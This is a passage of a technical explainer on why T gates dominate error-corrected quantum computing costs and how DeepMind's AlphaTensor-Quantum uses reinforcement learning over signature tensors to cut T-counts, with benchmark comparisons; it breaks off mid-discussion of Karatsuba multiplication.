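# Google DeepMind's AI for cheaper quantum circuits, from AlphaTensor-Quantum to the Gemini 4 agent teams

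## Why T gates dominate the cost of a quantum algorithm

Quantum circuit optimisation means rewriting a quantum program so that it does the same job with fewer resource-intensive operations. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has built two AI systems that do this. Both are designed to reduce the number of T gates, a type of operation that is simple in theory but takes far more resources on a machine that corrects its own errors.

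### Qubits, gates and errors

A bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition, a combination of the states |0⟩ and |1⟩ with complex weights. Measuring the qubit ends the superposition and gives either 0 or 1. A register of N qubits has 2^N weights, one for every string of N bits. A gate is an elementary operation that changes these weights, usually acting on one, two or three qubits, and a circuit is a sequence of gates. A good quantum algorithm arranges its gates so that the weights of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers build up.

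Even a slight disturbance from outside can spoil a superposition. As Starr (2026) explains in *Google's Quantum Computer Just Achieved a Major Breakthrough With 'Magic States'*, a full-scale machine might therefore spend most of its resources checking its calculations for errors rather than doing them. Preskill (2025), in *Beyond NISQ*, found no persuasive theoretical argument that machines without such error correction have commercially viable applications.

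Naru News' *What is a logical qubit?* describes how engineers protect quantum information from errors. They spread one qubit's worth of information over a group of physical qubits and add checker qubits, which measure only whether neighbouring qubits are still in the right relation to each other. A mismatch shows where an error probably happened without revealing the information. The whole group works as one logical qubit. Engineers can't just copy each qubit several times and take a majority vote, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied and measuring it destroys the superposition. In 2024 Google built a logical qubit from 101 physical ones.

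Larger groups of qubits make fewer errors if the physical parts are good enough. On Google's Willow chip, the error rate per round of checks halved each of the two times the code was enlarged, according to Preskill. In 2026 Quantinuum announced a failure rate of 0.0005%, or about one failure in 200,000 rounds, from a group of 73 qubits. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reported this as a record. The experiment only preserved information and did no calculation with it.

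### Clifford gates, T gates and magic states

A quantum computer calculates by applying gates to logical qubits, and error correction makes some gates need far more resources than others. The gates that need few resources are the Clifford gates, which include the Hadamard gate H, which turns |0⟩ into an equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩; the S gate, which multiplies the weight of |1⟩ by i; and the CNOT, which flips one qubit if another is 1.

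An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates (the Gottesman–Knill theorem), so such a circuit offers no real quantum advantage. Adding a single kind of non-Clifford gate makes the set universal, meaning that its circuits can approximate any quantum operation as closely as one likes. The usual choice is the T gate, which multiplies the weight of |1⟩ by e^(iπ/4), an eighth of a full turn. *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) takes this division between Clifford and non-Clifford gates as the starting point for its optimiser. Two T gates in a row make an S gate, which is a Clifford gate and takes fewer resources than a single T gate.

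T gates require extra resources because of the error-correcting code. The surface code is a leading candidate for future machines because it needs only a flat grid of qubits that interact with their neighbours, but it has no efficient way to apply a T gate directly. *Halving the cost of quantum addition* (Gidney, 2017) describes the usual workaround. The machine prepares an extra qubit in a "magic state", here (|0⟩ + e^(iπ/4)|1⟩)/√2. It then applies a CNOT from the data qubit to the extra qubit, measures the extra qubit, and uses the result to decide whether the data qubit also needs an S gate. The steps after preparation use only Clifford gates and a measurement, so the magic state supplies the non-Clifford part of the operation. The measurement uses up the magic state, so each T gate needs a new one.

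Each magic state also has to be very accurate. The traditional method, distillation, runs a batch of inaccurate magic states through a checking circuit to produce fewer, more accurate ones. *Novel constructions for the fault-tolerant Toffoli gate* (Jones, 2012) estimates that a T gate made this way needs about 100 times the resources of a CNOT, measured in qubits multiplied by time steps. Gidney expected error-corrected computers to spend their time waiting for magic states, so a program's running time would depend on its number of T gates rather than its total number of gates. Ruiz and colleagues use the number of T gates, called the T-count, as their only measure of the resources a circuit needs.

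The figure of 100 is now out of date, or at least open to dispute. In *Magic state cultivation*, Gidney, Shutty and Jones (2024) proposed growing a single magic state instead of refining a batch, as distillation does. Cultivation starts the state in a small code, tests it repeatedly, discards it if the tests suggest an error, and moves the surviving states into a larger code. In their simulations, a cultivated state took roughly as many physical gates as a CNOT of the same reliability, and about a tenth of the qubits and time of earlier methods. However, to reach an error rate of two in a billion at the noise level they took as standard, the procedure discarded 99% of its attempts.

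Google has since tried cultivation on Willow. Starr reports that preparation errors fell by a factor of about 40 and that the states reached a fidelity of at least 99.99%, though only around 8% of attempts survived in the strictest runs. But in *The practical cost of magic state cultivation*, Mehta, Menon and colleagues (2026) noticed that the simulated resource estimates relied on a noiseless final measurement to decide which states to keep, and this measurement would destroy the state the program needs. With only the information available on a working machine, one version of the protocol needs 10% more resources than estimated for states with an error rate of one in ten million, but 3.7 times as many at one in a billion. Another version needs about five times the original estimate to reach its target.

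T gates still require substantial resources, but the amount depends on the protocol and the accuracy the program needs. In *Efficient magic state factories with a catalyzed |CCZ⟩ to 2|T⟩ transformation*, Gidney and Fowler (2018) were already writing of "the convenient approximation that magic states are the dominant cost". The approximation is still useful, but it becomes less accurate as magic states take fewer resources to produce, because qubits then account for a larger share of what the program uses.

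### The Toffoli gate and its three prices

Much of the T-count of a typical algorithm comes from Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate acts on three qubits and flips the third if the first two are both 1, so it takes |x, y, z⟩ to |x, y, z ⊕ xy⟩, where ⊕ is addition that ignores carries. If z starts at 0, the third qubit then holds "x AND y", which is why quantum programs use the gate wherever they do arithmetic.

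The third qubit is needed because quantum gates are reversible, meaning that their output always determines their input. An ordinary AND gate turns two bits into one and so loses information. The quantum version has to keep both inputs, so it writes the answer to the third qubit. An ancilla is a helper qubit used for such purposes. It starts in a known state and must be back in that state when the program has finished with it.

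A Toffoli gate built directly takes seven T gates, the fewest possible without ancillas or measurements. The computer search in *An algorithm for the T-count* (2013) ruled out every three-qubit circuit of this kind with six or fewer T gates.

Jones relaxed them and reduced the number of T gates to four. The starting point was a known four-T circuit that flips the target as a Toffoli gate does, but also multiplies the state by −i whenever both controls are 1. Jones applied this circuit to an ancilla in state |0⟩ instead of the real target. The ancilla then holds xy, and the unwanted factor appears exactly when the ancilla is 1, so a single S gate on the ancilla cancels it. A CNOT then applies the flip to the real target. Finally, Jones removed the ancilla with a measurement and, for one of its two outcomes, a Clifford correction.

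The lowest figure, two, is the number of T gates that can be made from the magic state used for one Toffoli gate. Gidney and Fowler designed a factory, a region of the machine set aside for making magic states, that turns eight lower-grade T states into one "CCZ state", a magic state that supplies a whole Toffoli gate. They also found a circuit that converts one CCZ state into exactly two T states, using an additional T state that remains available afterward. One CCZ state can therefore supply either one Toffoli gate or two T gates.

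The conversion rate of two T gates per Toffoli gate applies to a particular kind of factory. Actually building a Toffoli gate from T gates takes at least four, according to a proof Gidney cites. A circuit with 1,000 Toffoli gates has a T-count of 7,000, 4,000 or 2,000 depending on the conversion rate, even though it computes the same thing, so a reported saving means little unless both T-counts use the same rate.

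### Clearing a helper qubit by measuring it

An ancilla that holds xy has to be cleared after use. Its value depends on x and y, and this link, a form of entanglement, would stop the weights elsewhere in the computation from cancelling as they should. Measuring the ancilla in the ordinary way and then resetting it would reveal xy and collapse part of the superposition. The standard remedy is uncomputation, which means running the step backwards. For a Toffoli gate, that is done by applying the same gate again, because z ⊕ xy ⊕ xy is just z, but the second gate doubles the number of T gates the step needs.

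To add two n-bit binary numbers, a circuit works through the columns from right to left and computes a carry for each, using about one Toffoli gate per column. It later has to remove the carries, which takes about one more Toffoli gate per column. The Cuccaro adder, a standard design, therefore uses about 2n Toffoli gates. At four T gates per Toffoli gate, that is about 8n T gates, a figure that Gidney notes had stood for over a decade.

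Gidney's adder uses four T gates to compute each AND into a fresh ancilla, but none to erase it. It erases the AND by measurement-based uncomputation, which applies a Hadamard gate to the ancilla and then measures it. The outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the value of xy, so the measurement reveals nothing about xy. If the outcome is 0, no correction is needed. If it is 1, the part of the superposition in which x and y are both 1 has picked up a minus sign. A controlled-Z gate, which is a Clifford gate, corrects this by flipping the sign of exactly that part.

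*Measurement-based uncomputation of quantum circuits for modular arithmetic* (2024) describes an adder in which a measurement and a conditional controlled-Z replace the second Toffoli gate of each pair. For n-bit numbers, this technique reduces the number of Toffoli gates from about 2n to about n, and the T-count from about 8n to 4n. A five-bit adder needs 16 T gates. If the addition takes place only when a further control qubit is 1, the technique removes only a third of the Toffoli gates, according to *Performance Analysis of a Repetition Cat Code Architecture* (2023).

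Gidney also estimated how the new adder would affect factoring a 2,048-bit number, which would break a common form of encryption. The estimate dropped from 2 × 10¹² magic states to 8 × 10¹¹. Part of that drop is unrelated to the adder, because the older estimate had counted seven magic states for every Toffoli gate.

A single AND can be erased without T gates only while its ancilla is still available. But running a whole adder of this kind in reverse creates and erases all of its internal ANDs a second time, so undoing an addition takes another 4(n − 1) T gates. *Sum-of-squares compilation of matrix-model dynamics for NISQ and fault-tolerant hardware* (2026) stresses this for circuits that compute a value, use it once and then undo it.

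Gidney's adder also holds about n extra qubits while it runs, taking up space the machine could have used to make magic states. Gidney estimated the loss at 1/480 of a magic state per extra qubit for each successive round of measurement. This brings the total to about 4n + n²/480 magic states, which is less than the Cuccaro adder's 8n only for numbers shorter than 1,920 bits. Gidney warned that this crossover would move down as magic states took fewer resources to make, and cultivation reduces those resources.

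One measure that counts both resources is the spacetime cost, Q·T, the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) uses it for DeepMind's newer system. This measure can considerably change the size of a saving. On its own, the Cuccaro adder uses about 2n qubits and 8n T gates, for a spacetime cost of about 16n². Gidney's version uses about 3n qubits and 4n T gates, for a spacetime cost of about 12n², so it halves the T-count but reduces the spacetime cost by only a quarter. Inside a long program, the extra qubits usually matter less because other steps can reuse the same ancillas, so Ruiz and colleagues do not regard them as a serious limitation.

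### The distance to useful applications

Shirobokov and colleagues cite estimates that many of the most promising uses of quantum computers would need thousands of logical qubits and between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ logical operations. Early error-corrected machines should manage roughly a million operations. Preskill calls such a machine a "megaquop", short for a million quantum operations, and gives the example of a circuit about 10,000 steps deep on around 100 logical qubits. His rough guess is that running it would take tens of thousands of good physical qubits. He expects physicists to learn something from such a machine but doesn't promise commercial uses.

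The shortfall in operations is thus between a thousandfold and a billionfold. Better hardware can close part of this gap, and algorithms that need fewer operations have to close the rest. Savings in different parts of an algorithm can build on one another, so even a twofold saving on addition is useful against a gap this large. Until recently, people found nearly all such savings by hand, over many years.

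DeepMind has tried to automate the search in two ways. AlphaTensor-Quantum, which Ruiz and colleagues released as a preprint in February 2024 and published in a journal in 2025, uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to rewrite a given circuit with fewer T gates. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush announced the newer system on 23 November 2026 in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*. It uses teams of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 model to design whole quantum programs and to prove in Lean, a proof-checking language, that the programs are correct and use no more resources than stated.

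## How AlphaTensor-Quantum turns a circuit into a game

AlphaTensor-Quantum works on a three-dimensional table of 0s and 1s instead of editing a quantum circuit gate by gate. Conventional software first reduces the circuit to this table. The AI then looks for the fewest simple pieces that add up to the table, each corresponding to one T gate. Ruiz and colleagues took the table format from earlier work on circuit optimisation and the search method from AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that looks for faster ways to multiply matrices.

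### Isolating the T gates

The table can describe only circuits of CNOT and T gates. Most useful circuits also contain Hadamard gates, so compilation deals with these first. The software rewrites the circuit using only H, Z, S, T and CNOT gates, replacing every Toffoli gate with its direct seven-T form. A standard optimiser called phase teleportation then removes the T gates it can. This step runs early because it can merge T gates on opposite sides of a Hadamard gate, which the tensor methods cannot.

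Next, another algorithm rewrites the circuit to contain as few "internal" Hadamard gates as possible. A Hadamard gate is internal if T gates on both sides stop it from sliding to the beginning or the end of the circuit. In the sequence H T H T H, only the middle H is internal.

In a circuit of CNOT and T gates, every qubit always holds the XOR (⊕, addition without carries) of some of the input bits. Internal Hadamard gates are a problem because they turn a definite bit into a superposition, which this description doesn't cover. Heyfron and Campbell (2017), in *An Efficient Quantum Compiler that Reduces T Count*, replace each internal Hadamard gate with a construction that uses one ancilla. The ancilla starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1 and acts as a new input bit. Clifford gates link it to the data qubit, then the machine measures one of the two and flips the other if the outcome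 is 1. Moving this flip past the T gates to the end of the circuit always turns it into another Clifford correction, so it adds no T gates.

Each replacement adds a qubit. In the tests by Ruiz and colleagues, a five-qubit circuit for the quantum Fourier transform grew to 43 qubits, but their circuits for multiplication in finite fields needed no extra qubits.

The compiled circuit has Clifford gates at both ends and CNOT, T, S and Z gates in the middle. The software moves the S and Z gates out of the middle, along with the net effect of the CNOT gates. This leaves a single block of CNOT and T gates that contains all the non-Clifford gates. The block returns every qubit to its starting value and changes only the phases of the weights.

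### The phase polynomial

A T gate turns the phase by an eighth of a full turn if its qubit holds 1, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For input bits x = (x₁, …, x_N), the block therefore multiplies the state |x⟩ by e^(iπP(x)/4), where P(x), the circuit's phase polynomial, is the number of T gates whose qubit holds 1 when the gate acts. If a CNOT has just put x⊕y on a qubit, a T gate there adds the term x⊕y to P. Only the remainder of P after division by 8 matters, because eight eighths of a turn make a full turn.

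Different sums of XORs can describe the same operation, so comparing circuits requires a unique form. Ordinary arithmetic provides one:

x⊕y = x + y − 2xy

x⊕y⊕z = x + y + z − 2xy − 2xz − 2yz + 4xyz

A product of four variables would have a coefficient of 8 and drop out. Every block of CNOT and T gates therefore has a polynomial of the form

P(x) = Σ aᵢxᵢ + 2 Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + 4 Σ cᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ (mod 8)

with whole-number coefficients. Each kind of term corresponds to a gate. The aᵢ count T gates. The bᵢⱼ count controlled-S (CS) gates, which multiply the weight by i when two qubits are both 1. The cᵢⱼₖ count CCZ gates, which flip the sign when three qubits are all 1. Two T gates make an S gate, two CS gates make a controlled-Z gate, and two CCZ gates cancel. Even coefficients thus need only Clifford gates, and the non-Clifford content depends entirely on which coefficients are odd.

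The CCZ gate is the most important example, because a Hadamard gate on either side of one qubit turns it into a Toffoli gate. Flipping a sign is half a turn, or four eighths, so its phase polynomial is 4xyz. To build it from T gates, one has to write 4xyz as a sum of XORs. Rearranging the formulas above gives

4xyz = x + y + z − (x⊕y) − (x⊕z) − (y⊕z) + (x⊕y⊕z)

If all three bits are 1, the right-hand side is 3 − 0 + 1 = 4. If only x and y are 1, it is 2 − 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, as it should be. Amy and Mosca (2016) use the same gate as their example in *T-count optimization and Reed-Muller codes*. The direct Toffoli gate has seven T gates because each of the seven terms takes one, applied while a qubit holds that term's XOR. A term with a minus sign takes an inverse T gate, which also counts as one because it is a T gate followed by Clifford gates.

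The same algebra explains why the circuit behind Jones's Toffoli gate uses only four T gates. The circuit's extra factor of −i adds −2xy = −x − y + (x⊕y) to the polynomial. Three of the seven terms cancel, leaving z − (x⊕z) − (y⊕z) + (x⊕y⊕z). *Quantum circuits of T-depth one* (2012) derives this result.

### The signature tensor

Heyfron and Campbell use a signature tensor 𝒯 to record which coefficients are odd. For a block with N qubits, 𝒯 is an N × N × N table of 0s and 1s. If i, j and k are all different, the entry 𝒯ᵢⱼₖ is 1 when cᵢⱼₖ is odd. The same rule applies to the matching b if exactly two indices are equal, and to the matching a if all three are. The order of the indices makes no difference, so the table is symmetric.

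Each T gate contributes to this table in a simple way. Let u be a vector of N bits with a 1 for each input that appears in the T gate's XOR. With three qubits, x⊕z becomes (1,0,1). The T gate contributes the table u⊗u⊗u, whose entry at position (i, j, k) is the product uᵢuⱼuₖ. The signature tensor of a block with R T gates is the sum

𝒯 = u⁽¹⁾⊗u⁽¹⁾⊗u⁽¹⁾ + … + u⁽ᴿ⁾⊗u⁽ᴿ⁾⊗u⁽ᴿ⁾ (mod 2)

Mathematicians call this a Waring decomposition. The minimum number of terms is the tensor's symmetric rank, which equals the minimum number of T gates needed to implement the block without gadgets.

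For the CCZ gate, the seven vectors are all the three-bit vectors except (0,0,0). Four of them have a 1 in the first place, so the entry at (1,1,1) is 4, which is 0 modulo 2. Two have a 1 in both the first and second places, so the entry at (1,1,2) is 2, which is also 0 modulo 2. Only (1,1,1) has a 1 in all three places, so the entry at (1,2,3) is 1. The tensor therefore has six 1s, one for each ordering of 1, 2 and 3, and 21 zeros, as the polynomial 4xyz requires.

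Savings are possible because many sets of vectors add up to the same tensor. Amy and Mosca give an identity for four bits, which have 15 different XORs, counting the single bits. If a circuit has one T gate on each XOR, the 15 gates cancel completely, because for any input other than all zeros, exactly eight of the XORs equal 1, and eight eighths of a turn make a full turn, which has no effect. A circuit with T gates on 12 of these XORs can therefore use T gates on the other three instead, plus some Clifford gates.

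Ruiz and colleagues cite a proof that minimising the T-count is NP-hard, so no known method efficiently finds the smallest set in every large case. The corresponding problem for a two-dimensional table has a fast exact algorithm. Heyfron and Campbell adapted its ideas to three dimensions, but their version doesn't guarantee the minimum.

### TensorGame

AlphaTensor treated a closely related problem, finding faster ways to multiply matrices, as a game. Matrix multiplication can also be represented by a three-dimensional tensor, and each term in a decomposition of that tensor corresponds to one multiplication of numbers. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), Fawzi, Balog and colleagues adapted AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, to look for short decompositions. In arithmetic modulo 2, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply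 two 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications. The previous best method, which was about 50 years old, needed 49.

Ruiz and colleagues kept the single-player game, TensorGame, but changed its moves. The starting position is the circuit's signature tensor. On each move, the player chooses a vector u and subtracts u⊗u⊗u from the tensor, which is the same as adding it in arithmetic modulo 2. Each move earns a reward of −1. The game ends when every entry of the tensor is 0, and the chosen vectors then form a decomposition of the original tensor. Without gadgets, the number of moves equals the number of T gates. If the game is unfinished after a set number of moves (250 in their main setting), it counts as a failure and the player receives a further penalty.

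For the CCZ gate, a winning game goes as follows. The last column includes the reward for completing a gadget.

| Move | Vector | XOR | 1s left in the tensor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 6 | – |
| 1 | (1,0,0) | x | 7 | −1 |
| 2 | (0,1,0) | y | 8 | −1 |
| 3 | (0,0,1) | z | 9 | −1 |
| 4 | (1,1,0) | x⊕y | 13 | −1 |
| 5 | (1,0,1) | x⊕z | 19 | −1 |
| 6 | (1,1,1) | x⊕y⊕z | 8 | −1 |
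| 7 | (0,1,1) | y⊕z | 0 | +4 |

TensorGame requires planning, because even in this tiny game the position seems to get worse for five moves in a row. No first move reduces the number of 1s, so a program that simply tried to clear as many as possible on each move could not get started.

The number of possible moves is also enormous. In the original AlphaTensor, a move consisted of three separate vectors u, v and w, because the tensor for matrix multiplication does not need a symmetric decomposition. With N bits in each vector, that would give 2^(3N) moves, or about 10⁵⁴ for 60 qubits. Requiring all three vectors to be the same reduces this to 2^N, or about 10¹⁸, which is still far too many to list and far more than the few hundred moves available in a Go position.

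### Rewards for gadgets

If every move earned a reward of −1, a Toffoli gate would always score −7. But a machine with the right magic-state factory can make a Toffoli gate with the resources needed for two T gates. The signature tensor can't represent this saving, so Ruiz and colleagues built it into the score.

After each move, the software checks whether the last seven vectors follow the pattern a, b, c, a+b, a+c, a+b+c, b+c, where a, b and c are linearly independent (none is 0 or a sum of others). Such a group is equivalent to one Toffoli gate, up to Clifford gates. The seventh move then earns +4 instead of −1, so the group totals −6 + 4 = −2. The software also looks for the pattern a, b, a+b, which is equivalent to a CS gate, up to Clifford gates. Building a CS gate directly takes three T gates, since 2xy = x + y − (x⊕y), but a single CCZ magic state can supply it and also counts as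 two T gates. The third move of this pattern therefore earns 0, so the group also totals −2.

A gadget's vectors must come one after another in the stated order. This rule excludes no solutions, because a sum of tensors doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The order also ensures that a Toffoli pattern never contains a CS pattern. Each vector can belong to only one gadget.

With these rewards, the shortest game can score worse than a much longer one. Fourteen vectors that form two Toffoli gadgets score −4, while five unrelated vectors score −5. The rewards, and every T-count that AlphaTensor-Quantum reports with gadgets, assume that a Toffoli gate counts as two T gates. If it counted as four, as in Jones's construction, the seventh move should earn +2, and the search might settle on different circuits.

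Gadgets also allow the search to arrive at the savings of measurement-based uncomputation, although nobody programmed that technique into it. Suppose a program computes xy into a helper qubit and later clears it with a second Toffoli gate. Once compilation has replaced the Hadamard gates, the two Toffoli gates become two CCZ gates that share the inputs x and y and have different third inputs, z and w. Their phases add up to

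4xyz + 4xyw = 4xy(z⊕w) (mod 8)

because z + w equals (z⊕w) + 2zw, and the extra term, 8xyzw, drops out. A single CCZ gate on x, y and z⊕w can therefore replace both. Ruiz and colleagues show this happening in a small benchmark circuit. The measurement in the human technique has a counterpart here too: it comes from the constructions that replaced the Hadamard gates.

### How the system learns to play

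A neural network guides the search. Its input is the current tensor, the last 20 moves and a number for how far the game has gone. It outputs the policy, which is a probability distribution over the next move, and a distribution over the total reward still to come. Since the network can't list 10¹⁸ probabilities, it generates a vector piece by piece, ten bits at a time for tensors of size 60.

Before each move, the program explores possible continuations by Monte Carlo tree search, a method inherited from AlphaZero. It runs 800 simulations from the current position. At each position s within a simulation, it follows the move a that maximises

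Q(s,a) + c(s) · π̂(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the estimated value of the move, π̂ is its share among the moves sampled from the network, and N is the number of earlier visits. The constant c sets how much exploration matters. The second part is large for moves that the network rates as promising but the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network supplies a sample of moves and an estimate of the outcome. After the simulations, the program picks its actual move with probabilities based on how often the search visited each one.

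Thousands of programs called "actors" play games, and one called the "learner" trains the network on the results and sends the actors updated versions. The tree search usually finds better moves than the network alone would, so training on the results improves the network, which in turn improves later searches.

The learner also trains on artificial demonstrations. Decomposing a tensor is hard, but it is easy to build one with a known decomposition by choosing random vectors and adding up their tensors. Ruiz and colleagues generated five million demonstrations for each experiment, each using between 1 and 125 vectors. They planted at least one gadget in 90% of them so that the network would learn the patterns. With the original AlphaTensor, Fawzi and colleagues had found that combining demonstrations with play on the real targets worked much better than either alone, even though random tensors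 don't have the same properties as the targets.

Symmetries add variety to the games with little extra computation. Each game begins with a random change of basis, which replaces the input bits with XORs of them. Clifford gates can carry out this change, so it doesn't change the T-count, and a solution in the new basis translates directly back. The change also preserves the gadget patterns, because they involve only sums of vectors. Swapping two moves that aren't part of a gadget turns a finished game into another valid one.

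The network design also had to change, because circuits lead to larger tensors than the matrices AlphaTensor worked on. Its main layers use attention, an operation that lets each part of the input draw on information from other parts. To save computation, "axial" attention works along one row or column at a time. After each such layer, Ruiz and colleagues mix a table X with its mirror image Xᵀ, in which rows and columns trade places:

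X ← β⊙X + (1 − β)⊙Xᵀ

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and β is a table of weights that the network learns. If every weight were ½, the result would be exactly symmetric, like the signature tensor, but learned weights did slightly better in the researchers' tests. They report that the new design runs about four times as fast as AlphaTensor's for tensors of size 30 and uses a third of the memory. In an appendix comparison, also at size 30, the difference in speed is smaller, at 11.4 training steps per second against about 6. In the same comparison, the mirroring considerably improved learning with almost no loss of speed.

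Each agent is trained for one type of circuit. One handled addition circuits, for example, and another handled multiplication in finite fields. An agent trains by repeatedly playing from the tensors it's supposed to solve, so training and solving are largely the same process. Zen, Nägele and Marquardt (2025) point out in *Reusability Report* that every new application therefore needs its own lengthy training. For the finite-field circuits, which needed extra help, Ruiz and colleagues used a version of the game that automatically completes a Toffoli gadget after any three linearly independent moves in a row.

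### Why a finished game gives a correct circuit

Poor choices by the neural network in TensorGame can only lead to a longer solution or an unfinished game. If the tensor reaches zero, the chosen vectors form a decomposition of the original tensor. Two circuits of CNOT and T gates perform the same operation, up to Clifford gates, exactly when their signature tensors are equal.

This follows from the phase polynomial. If two circuits have the same tensor, the same coefficients are odd in both, so the polynomials differ only by even amounts, which Clifford gates can supply. If the tensors differ anywhere, at least one coefficient is odd in one circuit and even in the other, and Clifford gates cannot supply an odd difference. A new circuit can therefore be checked by adding up its vectors' tensors modulo 2 and comparing the result with the original tensor, as Ruiz and colleagues did for their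 results, without simulating the circuit or testing it on sample inputs.

Turning the vectors back into a circuit is routine. For each vector, CNOT gates collect the required XOR on a single qubit, a T gate acts on it, and the same CNOT gates in reverse order restore the qubit. A Toffoli or CS gadget replaces its whole group of vectors. The result may differ from the original circuit by some Clifford gates. Heyfron and Campbell show how to calculate these gates and add them.

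However, the guarantee applies only once the tensor exists. A bug in the compilation software could produce the wrong tensor, and the game would then solve the wrong problem. Ruiz and colleagues checked the compilation steps with feynver, a tool that tries to prove that two circuits are equal. Its proofs are reliable, but it is sometimes inconclusive and is slow for large circuits, so they used it only where practical. They also assumed that every measurement introduced with the Hadamard replacements would give 0, because their software didn't generate the corrections for an outcome of 1. Those corrections contain only Clifford gates, so leaving them out doesn't affect the T-count. They didn't assemble the optimised circuits for the study, although they later released code that does. The evidence for the T-counts is therefore strong, but a decomposition needs further work before it becomes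 a program that can run. DeepMind's newer system instead proves its programs correct in Lean.

### The limits of an exact search

The test that makes the results trustworthy also limits the search to exact circuits. A single wrong entry in the tensor means the circuit performs a different operation, so AlphaTensor-Quantum can't offer an approximate circuit that uses fewer T gates. If a program computes a square root to 20 binary digits when the application needs only 12, the optimiser will preserve all 20. Someone has to choose the lower precision and write a new circuit before the search begins. Ruiz and colleagues mention approximate circuits as a possible extension.

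The starting circuit also matters because compilation fixes the tensor, and a different arrangement of Hadamard gates could lead to a tensor with a lower rank. For some small circuits, Ruiz and colleagues used the theorem prover Z3 to show that no shorter decomposition of the given tensor exists, but another way of compiling the same program might still do better. Even with the tensor fixed, AlphaTensor-Quantum started from circuits for ordinary long multiplication in finite fields and found versions whose number of Toffoli gates grows as slowly as in Karatsuba's method, a well-known shortcut for multiplication.

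Size is the most immediate restriction. The tensor has N³ entries, and every internal Hadamard gate increases N. In the benchmark tests, Ruiz and colleagues split any circuit that exceeded 60 qubits after compilation, although they went up to 72 in a separate experiment. Their software starts with many small pieces and merges neighbouring ones at random as long as the result stays within the limit. It repeats this 1,000 times and keeps the version with the fewest pieces. Even a small circuit may need splitting. One for Grover's search algorithm has only nine qubits, but after compilation it had to be split into pieces of 58 and 27 qubits.

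AlphaTensor-Quantum then optimises each piece separately, so T gates in different pieces cannot cancel or form a gadget together. Without gadgets, it did worse than earlier optimisers on several of the circuits it had to split, including the one for Grover's algorithm. Ruiz and colleagues think the splitting is probably the cause, because their system usually matched or beat the older methods on the individual pieces.

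## Benchmark results, reproduction and rival optimisers

In 2024, AlphaTensor-Quantum matched or beat the lowest published T-count on most circuits in a standard test set. By 2026, programs that use no machine learning and run on a single processor had matched it on every circuit in the set and beaten it on many.

### The original tests

Ruiz and colleagues tested the system on 35 circuits that researchers had long used to compare optimisers. Most are arithmetic or logic circuits, such as adders, multipliers and Toffoli gates with extra controls. They ran two versions of the system on each circuit, one with the reward for gadgets and one without it.

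For AlphaTensor-Quantum without gadgets, the table's baseline is the lowest T-count that any earlier optimiser had reached. Those optimisers didn't use gadgets, so for the version with gadgets the baseline is the original circuit's T-count, counting two T gates for each Toffoli gate. That baseline is easier to beat because nobody had optimised the circuit. An asterisk marks circuits that the researchers had to split into pieces.

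| Circuit | Best earlier count | AlphaTensor-Quantum | Original, with gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum, with gadgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication in GF(2⁴) | 47 | 39 | 32 | 18 |
| Multiplication in GF(2⁷) | 167 | 104 | 98 | 44 |
| Multiplication in GF(2¹⁰) | 350 | 196 | 200 | 92 |
| Barenco Toff₁₀ (a Toffoli gate with ten controls) | 84 | 83 | 64 | 32 |
| Mod-Red₂₁ (modular reduction) | 55 | 51 | 34 | 22 |
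| Mod-Adder₁₀₂₄ (modular addition)* | 798 | 762 | 570 | 500 |
| 8-bit adder* | 129 | 139 | 114 | 94 |
| QCLA-Mod₇ (modular addition)* | 165 | 199 | 118 | 122 |
| Grover-5* | 44 | 152 | 96 | 66 |

The system could process 28 of the 35 circuits without splitting them. Without gadgets, it beat the best earlier T-gate count on 17 of these and matched it on the other 11. The big savings were all in finite-field multiplication. On each of the nine other circuits it improved, it saved between one and four T gates.

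AlphaTensor-Quantum did less well on the seven split circuits. It improved two, tied on one and did worse on four, including the 8-bit adder, where it needed 139 T gates compared with 129. Even with gadgets, two fast adders ended up with more T gates than they started with, including QCLA-Adder₁₀, which went from 68 to 94.

AlphaTensor-Quantum's worst loss, 152 T gates against 44 on Grover-5, probably comes from an unfair comparison. The 44 is from Heyfron and Campbell, whose results table lists a Grover-5 circuit that starts with only 52 T gates. The version that Ruiz and colleagues optimised has 48 Toffoli gates, or 336 T gates when decomposed directly. Later optimisers haven't got the larger version below 143, so the real shortfall looks closer to nine gates than 108.

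The researchers used the theorem prover Z3 on results with at most 20 T gates and proved seven counts optimal for the given tensor: 7 for Mod 5₄ (a five-qubit arithmetic circuit), 13 for each of two designs of a Toffoli gate with three controls (Barenco Toff₃ and NC Toff₃), 17 for multiplication in GF(2²) and for Mod-Mult₅₅, and 19 for NC Toff₄ and the adder VBE-Adder₃. Existing methods had already reached the minimum on six of the seven, so there was almost no room for improvement on the smallest circuits.

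### Multiplication in finite fields

The finite field GF(2^m) is a number system with 2^m elements, each written as m bits. Adding two elements is a bitwise XOR, which needs only CNOT gates. Multiplying them means treating each element's bits as polynomial coefficients, multiplying the two polynomials, and reducing the result to m bits by a fixed rule. Some elliptic-curve cryptography uses these fields, and the benchmark circuits come from a quantum attack on that cryptography.

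The original circuits use long multiplication, which takes one Toffoli gate for every pair of bits, or m² in total. Karatsuba's method needs fewer. It splits each polynomial into two halves, a = a_L + a_R·tʰ and b = b_L + b_R·tʰ, where h is half the length. The product then has three parts: a_L·b_L, a_R·b_R and the cross term a_L·b_R + a_R·b_L. Computed directly, these take four half-length multiplications. But in arithmetic modulo 2,

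a_L·b_R + a_R·b_L = (a_L + a_R)(b_L + b_R) + a_L·b_L + a_R·b_R

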